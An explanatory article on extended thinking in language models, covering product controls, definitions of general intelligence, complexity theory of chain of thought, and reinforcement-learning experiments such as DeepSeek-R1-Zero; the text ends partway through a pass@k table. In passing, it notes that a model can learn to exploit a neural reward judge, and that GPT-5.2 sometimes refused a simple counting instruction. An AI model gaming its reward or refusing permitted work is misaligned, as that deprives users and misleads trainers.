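# Extended Thinking in Language Models and Whether It Is Progress Toward General Intelligence

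## What extended thinking is and what "general intelligence" is taken to mean

Extended thinking is a mode in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes long intermediate working before it answers. The working is usually separate from the reply, and the user may see a summary of it or nothing at all. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind in September 2024. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sold models that think by default, and users could no longer turn the thinking off on several of them.

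Models that think before answering do much better on hard mathematics and programming than models that answer straight away. Some people see this gain as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the range of the human intellect. Others see it as an improvement only on problems whose answers a computer can check. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to the phrase "general intelligence", which has at least three meanings in current use, so a result can be progress under one meaning and nearly irrelevant under another.

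### What a written step adds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, the computer runs the text so far through a network with a fixed number of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the previous layer. One run through the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

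In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, information moves in one direction through a fixed number of layers. Anything a model must work out before the first token of its answer therefore has to fit into a single pass. Only the token it has just produced goes from the last layer back to the first. If a calculation needs more than one pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result, and the next pass can start from there.

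Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, has a small example: find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. A model that answers at once has to produce "21" with nothing written between the question and the answer. Every step of the calculation, or some shortcut that replaces the steps, must happen inside the network. With thinking on, the model writes out Euclid's method, which divides the larger number by the smaller and then keeps dividing by the remainder:

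- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero, 21, is the answer. Each line requires one division, and both numbers it uses are already in the text. A good model may well get this answer without writing out the steps, since the numbers are small. But Euclid's method usually takes well over a hundred divisions for two hundred-digit numbers, and the network has the same number of layers for them as for 1071 and 462.

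Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. According to Anthropic, Claude uses its thinking to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. A model that answers directly can do little of this, because it cannot revise a token after writing it.

Extended thinking uses computation while the model answers, which researchers call test-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of thinking tokens. Customers pay for these as output tokens. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were used for thinking.

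### From a way of prompting to a kind of model

Researchers were prompting language models to reason in steps before companies released products with extended thinking. In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that large models solved far more arithmetic word problems when a few worked solutions came before the question. The models imitated the format and wrote out steps of their own. Small models mostly did not improve. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step". Neither group trained the models any further, so whatever the steps drew on was already in the models. This is still relevant to the argument about what later training contributed.

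OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason step by step without being prompted to. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. When an automatic check decides whether an answer is right, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model trained this way to write long chains of thought unprompted is called a reasoning model. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. The company hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary.

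DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. It published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), described the training and made the chain of thought visible. Outside researchers could then reproduce the training method, change it and read the model's chain of thought. A large share of the published experiments on reasoning models use R1 or models built in the same way.

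Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a month later, with a switch for turning extended thinking on or off. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic stressed that the switch gave the same model more time, rather than calling up a different model with its own strategy. This allowed an unusually clean comparison, which Anthropic ran on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points, and each equal gain took more additional tokens than the last.

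Since then, thinking has become standard in leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list always-on thinking for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers on 10 November, calling it its strongest model (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers*, 2026). OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, followed on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If that is right, comparing how long different models think is a poor way to judge the quality of their thinking.

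### The controls in late 2026

At first, developers who built on these models controlled thinking by setting a token budget, and some older Claude models still take one. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* sets the minimum at 1,024 tokens and suggests starting at 16,000 or more for complex tasks. This budget is a target, and the model may stop well short of it. Google Cloud explains that on Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, the budget is an upper limit, and if the developer doesn't set one, the model adjusts its own thinking up to 8,192 tokens.

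Both companies have since replaced the numeric token budget with a named level, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject a token budget. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though few of its models accept every value.

An effort setting controls thinking less strictly than a token budget does. Anthropic calls it soft guidance and promises no particular token count. At the "low" level Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, at "high" it almost always thinks, and at "max" it always thinks, with no constraint on depth. Within those bounds the model determines whether a request needs thinking and how much, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. OpenAI and Google describe the same behaviour in their own models. The prompt also affects how much the model thinks, and Anthropic suggests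 that developers who want less thinking ask for a direct answer. The only strict limit is on total output, including thinking, which is 128,000 tokens for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A model that reaches its limit while still thinking may return no answer, and OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Because the model regulates how long it thinks, the effect of thinking is hard to measure. The model thinks longest about the questions it finds hard, and it also gets more of those wrong, so comparing its answers by length of thinking could make thinking look harmful. A fair test has to use the same questions at different thinking settings.

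Even that has become harder, because many of the newest models don't allow thinking to be turned off. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an error when a request tries to disable it, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject the setting "none". Google Cloud lists the same restriction for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, still accepts the off setting at high effort or below, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lets developers turn off the thinking before the response while keeping short progress notes between its actions. For the strongest models, outsiders can compare different amounts of thinking but have no baseline without it.

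Those actions are the other large change since 2024. Current models can call tools, which means they can use other software to search the web, run a program or open a file, and then read the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did its thinking before it acted. The Claude 4 models added thinking between tool calls, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, and OpenAI's current models also do this. A model can now write a guess, run a program to test it and continue from the result, so part of any improvement on such work comes from the tools and from the harness, the software that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees.

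Models also keep their thinking for longer than they used to. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it available. Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude models numbered 4.6 and above keep earlier thinking in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, that window holds a million tokens. The retained thinking does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without it unless the harness has saved notes and feeds them back in.

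Over the same period, people have been able to read less and less of the thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full chain of thought, the Claude 4 models returned a summary, and the newest Claude models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Anthropic says that no setting returns the raw text, which it withholds to prevent misuse, and that a different model writes the summaries. OpenAI and Google also offer optional summaries and pass on the reasoning in encrypted form. Independent researchers studying how reasoning text relates to answers therefore have to rely on open models such as R1, or on what companies choose to publish about their own models.

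### One long chain and many parallel attempts

A model can use more computation on a question in two ways, and benchmark reports often mix them. It can write one longer chain of reasoning, in which later steps build on earlier ones, or it can answer the question many times independently, after which some procedure picks one answer. The simplest procedure is a majority vote. Another uses a second model to score the attempts and picks the highest-scoring one.

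Anthropic tested the parallel method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The system scored 84.8% using computation equal to 256 independent samples, a trained scoring model and up to 64,000 thinking tokens per attempt. The released product did not include parallel sampling. OpenAI now sells a "pro" mode that it says performs "more model work" on a question and bills for the total, which could mean a longer chain of thought or several attempts.

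The two methods fail in different ways. In the divisor problem, 256 instant guesses cannot use one another's remainders, so parallel sampling adds no depth to the calculation. A vote removes random slips but doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. A good scoring model can select a correct answer that only a minority of attempts found, but not one that no attempt found. Researchers measure this upper limit on any selection method with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

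The distinction between extended thinking and repeated sampling is less sharp in practice. When a model tries one approach, drops it and tries another within a long chain of thought, it does in a single text some of what sampling does across many. If most of the benefit of thinking came from such retries, a model that answers briefly could, with more attempts, match a model that thinks. If most of it came from steps that build on each other, extra attempts would not be enough.

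### Three meanings of general intelligence

The term AGI is nearly thirty years old, and its early definitions emphasized different abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wrote of systems that rival the human brain and can serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The description in that book includes the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. Usefulness at human work and the ability to learn new things have since become the basis of separate definitions.

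One current definition of artificial general intelligence, proposed by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) in *A Definition of AGI*, is AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from more than a century of test results. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory, the storage of new long-term memories, vision and speed, and weight each at 10% to favour breadth. This matters for extended thinking because a model with full marks in reasoning and mathematics but none elsewhere would score only 20%.

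Burnell and colleagues also arrive at ten faculties, with reasoning, learning and memory listed separately, but they prefer a profile of scores to a single total. For each faculty, they would compare a system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They think a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty probably cannot do some tasks that most people can. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they concede the odd implication that a person with a calculator would count as more intelligent. Extended thinking raises a milder version of the same puzzle, since a scratchpad is an aid, though one that people also use.

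In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice data. A chess program that beats every human cannot use its chess skill to learn another game. Chollet would measure how well a system handles tasks it was not prepared for, relative to its prior knowledge and experience. He based his ARC-AGI puzzles on this definition. Under it, a high mathematics score after practice on a vast number of problems is also weak evidence of intelligence, however long and careful the written reasoning looks.

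The third meaning is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", regardless of how a system acquired its skills or whether its abilities resemble a person's. Hendrycks and colleagues set this meaning aside and describe their subject as human-level AI rather than economy-level AI. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. An educated adult cannot outperform surgeons, tax lawyers and electrical engineers at their own jobs, so a system could match that adult's breadth of ability without meeting the charter's definition. A system trained heavily in each major occupation might satisfy the charter while still learning new things slowly.

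Fluid reasoning is the human ability that extended thinking most resembles. Psychologists use the term for solving new problems that learned routines do not cover. Hendrycks and colleagues call their nearest equivalent on-the-spot reasoning, which includes deduction, finding the rule behind a set of observations, planning, understanding what other people believe, and adapting to feedback. A test of adaptation might ask someone to sort cards by an unstated rule, telling them only "right" or "wrong" after each card.

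Psychologists treat fluid reasoning as one component of intelligence because of how test scores group together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the evidence for a general factor. But scores on tests of fluid reasoning, which use new problems, correlate more closely with each other than with scores for vocabulary, memory or speed. Fluid reasoning also tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary stays stable for decades. A machine could therefore gain a great deal of fluid reasoning and remain deficient in the other components. It is hard to judge whether a language model has gained any, because a problem is new only relative to what the solver has already seen, and the model has been trained on much of what people have put online. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues call for test questions that are kept private.

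### Three questions for the evidence

Extended thinking would count as progress if it let a model solve a kind of problem that it fails without thinking however many attempts it gets, so that pass@k without thinking stays near zero as k grows. A similar test applies to the training, comparing the reasoning model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to reason or follow instructions. The gain would be narrow if thinking mostly turned an answer that the model found once in fifty tries into one that it finds nearly every time. That reliability can be worth a lot of money, and it matters under the charter's definition, but it would not widen the range of problems the model can solve.

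The next question is whether the gain transfers, meaning that it carries over to subjects and problems not included in the training. Training for reasoning relies heavily on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. If a model trained on those also became better at legal analysis, medical diagnosis or unfamiliar puzzles, it would have learned something like a general method. That would fit Chollet's definition, provided the model did not need much practice in the new subject. If instead the improvements were smaller in subjects less like the checkable problems, extended thinking would be a way to build specialists, and each further subject would need its own training.

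Does thinking also make up for abilities that models lack, such as lasting memory? The definition based on breadth is the strictest standard here, because strength in one ability does not count toward another. Thinking would be progress if it let a model, perhaps with saved notes, remember what it learned on Monday and use it unprompted on Friday as a person would, or if it repaired weaknesses in areas like vision. The result would be narrow if reasoning scores rose far above those of most people while the missing abilities did not improve, making the model's uneven (often called "jagged") profile more uneven.

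## What theory proves about answering step by step

Whether written steps let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have answered it for idealised transformers. They study what a transformer could compute with perfect weights as the input grows, rather than what it has learned. A forward pass can do a huge number of operations in parallel, because each layer works on every position of the text at once. But an operation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer, so the fixed number of layers limits only how many operations the pass can do in sequence.

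Writing a token lifts this limit because the next pass can start from the written result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The model can write more steps for longer inputs, even though its number of layers is fixed.

### Three classes of problems

To measure the gain, theorists compare networks with circuits made of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output, so it counts the operations that have to happen in sequence. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Three classes matter here:

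- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Their gates may take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with at most two inputs per gate and a depth that grows with the logarithm of n. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

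TC0 lies inside NC1, and NC1 lies inside P. Most researchers believe that all three differ, but nobody has proved it. Even whether TC0 equals P is open, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Many of the results below therefore carry a condition such as "unless TC0 = NC1".

A transformer that answers without writing steps can solve only problems in TC0. To prove this, theorists replace each part of each layer with a small circuit of constant depth. Since the number of layers is also constant, so is the depth of the stacked circuits. The circuits need majority gates because attention, which gathers information from other positions in the text, averages over many numbers. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has about log n bits, where n is the length of the text, which is roughly enough to record a position in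 it.

TC0 includes many problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, which is called parity. A single pass could in principle do all of these.

### What each amount of thinking adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it writes. Combined with the results of Li and colleagues and the later work in the survey, the picture looks like this:

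| Thinking tokens for an input of length n | What an ideal transformer can solve | Is this more than a single pass can do? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No |
| About n | Every finite-state problem, and nothing that needs much more than n² time | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Yes, if TC0 ≠ P |
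| No limit | Anything a computer can compute | Yes, without any conjecture |

A logarithmic number of steps is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens. With a two-symbol vocabulary, 20 tokens can form only about a million chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it, so the steps don't have to happen in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal's own limit for this case was slightly looser than TC0, but they too could not name a problem that so few steps would help solve.

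With about as many steps as the input has symbols, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. With polynomially many steps, it can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token per machine step. The hard part is determining which symbol the machine is reading, since the transformer has no tape. It adds up the machine's past movements to get its current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

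Merrill and Sabharwal's construction assumes idealised attention, which spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores everything else, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation used in real networks. In Li and colleagues' construction, each written token gives the value of one gate in a circuit, so a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens. They allow a different network for each input length.

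One version of the result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. If the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of bits, a single pass can compute only what constant-depth circuits without majority gates can, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity. The same kind of network can compute parity if it writes n steps. Real models do use fixed-size numbers, and one common 16-bit format cannot store 257 exactly. But the limit on what a single pass can compute only takes effect on long inputs, and Li and colleagues found that at the lengths they tested, their 16-bit networks behaved more like the stronger kind, which can use majority gates.

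### Five objects, reordered again and again

The standard example of a problem that seems to need steps in sequence is applying a series of reorderings to five objects. For example, four instructions might reorder the row A B C D E. Each instruction lists the positions in the current row from which to fill the new one, so (2 3 1 4 5) turns A B C D E into B C A D E.

- (2 3 1 4 5) gives B C A D E
- (1 2 5 3 4) gives B C E A D
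- (5 1 2 3 4) gives D B C E A
- (1 3 2 5 4) gives D C B A E

A model that answers in a single pass has to produce the last row without writing down any of the others. It could merge instructions in pairs instead of going through them in order, combining the first with the second and the third with the fourth in the same layer, and then merging the two results. This takes six rounds for 64 instructions and ten for 1,024. A long enough list will need more rounds than the network has layers, however many it has.

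In 1986 David Barrington proved that if constant-depth circuits with majority gates (the class TC0) could solve this problem, they could solve everything in NC1. So unless TC0 = NC1, no method, however clever, lets a single pass through a fixed number of layers handle long lists. The argument needs at least five objects, because a constant-depth method exists for four or fewer.

The problem is easy if the model can write out its steps. It writes down the current row after each instruction, and the next row depends only on that row and one more instruction. In the format Li and colleagues used, each row takes seven tokens, five for the objects and two for the brackets. The four instructions above take 28 tokens to state and 28 to work through, and a thousand instructions would take 7,000 for each. Using a separate token for each of the 120 possible orders would reduce this to 1,000 for each,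 but the total would still grow in proportion to the number of instructions.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy on each position of the final row mostly stayed at around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. With steps, the networks learned the task well. To test whether the improvement came from the extra information in the training data, the researchers also trained networks to predict the intermediate rows without writing them out and reading them back. Those networks did not learn the task well either, so the improvement depended on reusing the written rows.

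Repeated sampling does not replace the steps here. If a network guesses at random among the 120 possible orders, 500 attempts will include the right one more than 98% of the time, so pass@k rises towards 100% even though the network has solved nothing. Identifying the correct guess still requires the sequential work.

### How many steps some problems need

The results so far show that certain problems need more than log n written steps if the usual conjectures are true. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves much stronger limits without any conjecture, but for a simplified network in which each attention unit reads from exactly one position. For any finite-state problem, such a network either needs no written steps or needs a number that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. The reorderings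 are of the second kind, so writing a row for every instruction is the best possible method up to a constant factor.

Their proof fixes some of the input symbols so that all the attention units attend only to those. If the chain is too short, the remaining symbols cannot affect the answer. In parity, every symbol affects the answer, so a short chain must sometimes give the wrong result. Amiri and colleagues proved similar limits for the middle digit of a product, the median of a list, and whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. These are worst-case limits. It is unknown whether a more realistic kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

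The constant factor leaves some room for shorter reasoning. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits and could leave out about two of every three steps before accuracy fell.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that only a limited amount of information can pass from any earlier part of the text to the later part while the network produces one token. Under this assumption, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros also takes a number of tokens proportional to its length. This result depends on the bandwidth limit, because a single majority gate solves the problem, and a transformer that can average over the whole input precisely enough can solve it in one pass.

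Tomlinson and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that still allowed reasoning to be turned off. For the majority problem, they used strings of 5 to 101 symbols. They used inputs of similar size for two other problems, finding three numbers that add up to a multiple of a given number and finding a path between two points. Without reasoning, accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens rose roughly linearly with input size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the model was nearly perfect without reasoning.

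The straight line alone is weak evidence for the theory, since a model might go through every item even when it doesn't need to. A test with word limits gives better evidence. On the number and path problems, limits of 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect scores at the largest size. So the model needed a certain amount of text, but normally used more than that.

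More steps do not make every problem practical to solve. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the hardest problems in NP, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, cannot be solved with chains of polynomial length unless P = NP. A model that thinks for longer on such a problem faces the same rapid growth in the number of possibilities as any other computer.

### What a network could compute and what training finds

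Parity lies in TC0, and theorists have built transformers by hand that compute it in a single pass. Yet transformers trained on it consistently fail on long strings unless they can write steps. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation in 2024, which Amiri and colleagues build on. Changing any single bit changes the answer, and a transformer can represent a function this sensitive only with weights so finely tuned that a slight change ruins the result. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights and rarely finds such exact values. If the network writes the running parity after each bit, each token it writes depends on only two symbols, and the weights no longer have to be so exact.

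The same theory predicts where errors in multiplication will occur. The middle digits of a product depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers, while those at the ends depend on few. Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply 12-digit binary numbers without steps and found that it got both ends right but made errors concentrated in the middle digits. Small networks that wrote out a suitable procedure succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 digits. So steps can help in practice even where the complexity classes allow an answer in one pass.

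In all these experiments, however, the researchers designed the steps and trained the networks to reproduce them. A reasoning model that learns from rewards for correct answers has to find useful steps by itself, which can be far harder. For example, if the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, there are exponentially many possible subsets. Several groups have proved that learning becomes easier when the training data include the intermediate steps. Neither the experiments nor the proofs establish how often reinforcement learning will discover such steps without help.

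Apart from the number of layers, the structure of the training data may also explain why steps help. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski et al., 2023) points out that people experience things that are close together in time and space, and that training text likewise tends to connect things that belong to the same topic. A model may have read many times that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris has an oceanic climate, but rarely anything that directly connects France to its capital's climate. When asked about the climate of France's capital, it will probably do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because both steps then use associations that are common in the data.

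Two steps would fit easily into a single pass of any large network, so the gain in this case comes from how the knowledge is arranged. This explanation fits ordinary questions better than the complexity results do, since few ordinary questions need a thousand operations in sequence. It also suggests that thinking can join facts the model has learned separately, but that writing more steps will not supply a link missing from both the model and the prompt.

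### Steps kept inside the network

A model can also do more sequential computation without writing out its steps. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers again before it produces any text, and a design called Coconut feeds the last internal state back as input in place of a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares both designs with written reasoning.

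Internal reasoning needs fewer rounds when many parts of a problem can be solved at the same time, because a large enough internal state can hold the results of many small calculations, while a token can hold only one. In an experiment with 64 reordering operations, a looped transformer reached 100% accuracy with six loops, the same number of rounds as the pairwise method above. A model with written steps needed 32 steps and stayed at 0.8% with 16. Written steps were more accurate on a test of counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, where 64 steps reached 94.8% and eight loops reached 90.7%. The comparison also counts rounds rather than total work, and each loop processes the whole text again.

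Written reasoning has an advantage on problems that call for random sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has when there are too many to list. Each written token can be a random choice, so a model can run many random trials and combine the results. The internal steps are not random in the versions that Xu and Sato studied. The two advantages depend on different unproved conjectures.

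*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) shows a similar trade-off for questions that branch like a tree. One example asks which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. A model can look up all fifty mountains at once, but it can compare them only afterward. A network with about as many layers as the tree has levels can answer such questions without writing any intermediate steps. Unless TC0 = NC1, a network with a constant number of layers can't do this, but it can answer them by writing n tokens for an input of size n. Writing is slower, but it lets one fairly small network handle trees of any depth. In both comparisons, the extra power comes from doing more computation in sequence, and writing in language is a convenient way to do that.

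### Being able to run an algorithm

Kolaitis and Sengupta end their survey by calling the gap between these theorems and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will choose the right procedure for a new problem. They also assume that the network carries out every step correctly, whereas real models make mistakes that can build up over a long chain.

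A model can fail at a task even when the theory doesn't rule out success. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step in its reply, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. With internal reasoning on, it answered correctly almost every time.

An ordinary laptop can also run any algorithm in P, and its memory is far more reliable than a chain of thought. Nobody considers it generally intelligent for that, because a person has to write the program. Extended thinking similarly lets a language model carry out long procedures. For this to count as progress towards general intelligence in Chollet's sense, the model would also have to devise suitable procedures for unfamiliar problems. Theorems about what transformers can express do not establish whether it does.

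## Training experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The theorems do not establish what a model learns when the only feedback is whether its final answer was right, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Since April 2025, researchers have tested whether this training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable, mainly by giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

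### From eight attempts to one update

The training starts with a question whose answer a program can check, such as a contest problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with test cases. The model writes several answers to the same question, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An update to the weights then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. This process repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

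Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, compares the attempts at one question with each other. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of an attempt and a negative one lowers it. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, which is about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give these values:

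| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

Training therefore strongly raises the probability of a rare correct answer to a hard question. To restrain the updates, the method also limits how much a single update gains from changing a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

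Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes a pointless detour in a correct attempt more likely and a sound step in a failed attempt less likely. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many attempts they become more likely overall.

When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal their mean of 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance is about 0.16%. This is a good reason to doubt that the training can create an ability from nothing, though practice on problems the model sometimes solves might still bring harder ones within reach.

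### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In the best-documented large experiment, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a precursor to R1. Developers usually train a base model on many worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped that stage because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model explored. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and used a short prompt template with instructions to reason before answering. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. They didn't use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit its flaws.

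Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The gain looks somewhat larger than it was because the starting score is for a base model, which has had no training in answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant the company built from the same base, scored 39.2%.

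The responses also grew longer throughout training, although the model was not rewarded for length. It increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, though that doesn't prove it was checking anything. Guo and colleagues describe the growth in length as the model's own adaptation. However, they also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. The growth therefore depended partly on a limit the developers set.

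R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added more reinforcement learning and training on everyday tasks. Readers often notice how human R1's chain of thought sounds. Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to their design choices and warn against taking it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

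*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. The January preprint gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, about seven points below the later figure, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model and gave more detail on the training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The team also put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. In the revised paper, R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, so its high scores can't simply come from having seen the questions.

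The addition most relevant to the dispute over new ability is a description of the base model's training text, which came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI models, and a large part of the text was mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of written reasoning and could therefore produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning then found and strengthened. R1-Zero's reasoning built on what the base model had learned. DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked well enough without such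 examples.

### What pass@k measures

A score such as 77.9% is an average over single attempts, or pass@1, so it can't separate new ability from greater reliability. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, can help. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt almost always fails on a single try. Over 256 attempts, the chance that every one fails is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so pass@256 is about 92%. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, pass@256 is still about 23%.

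Researchers average these values over all the problems in a test, and the average can hide opposite changes. Here is an invented test of two problems, before and after training:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

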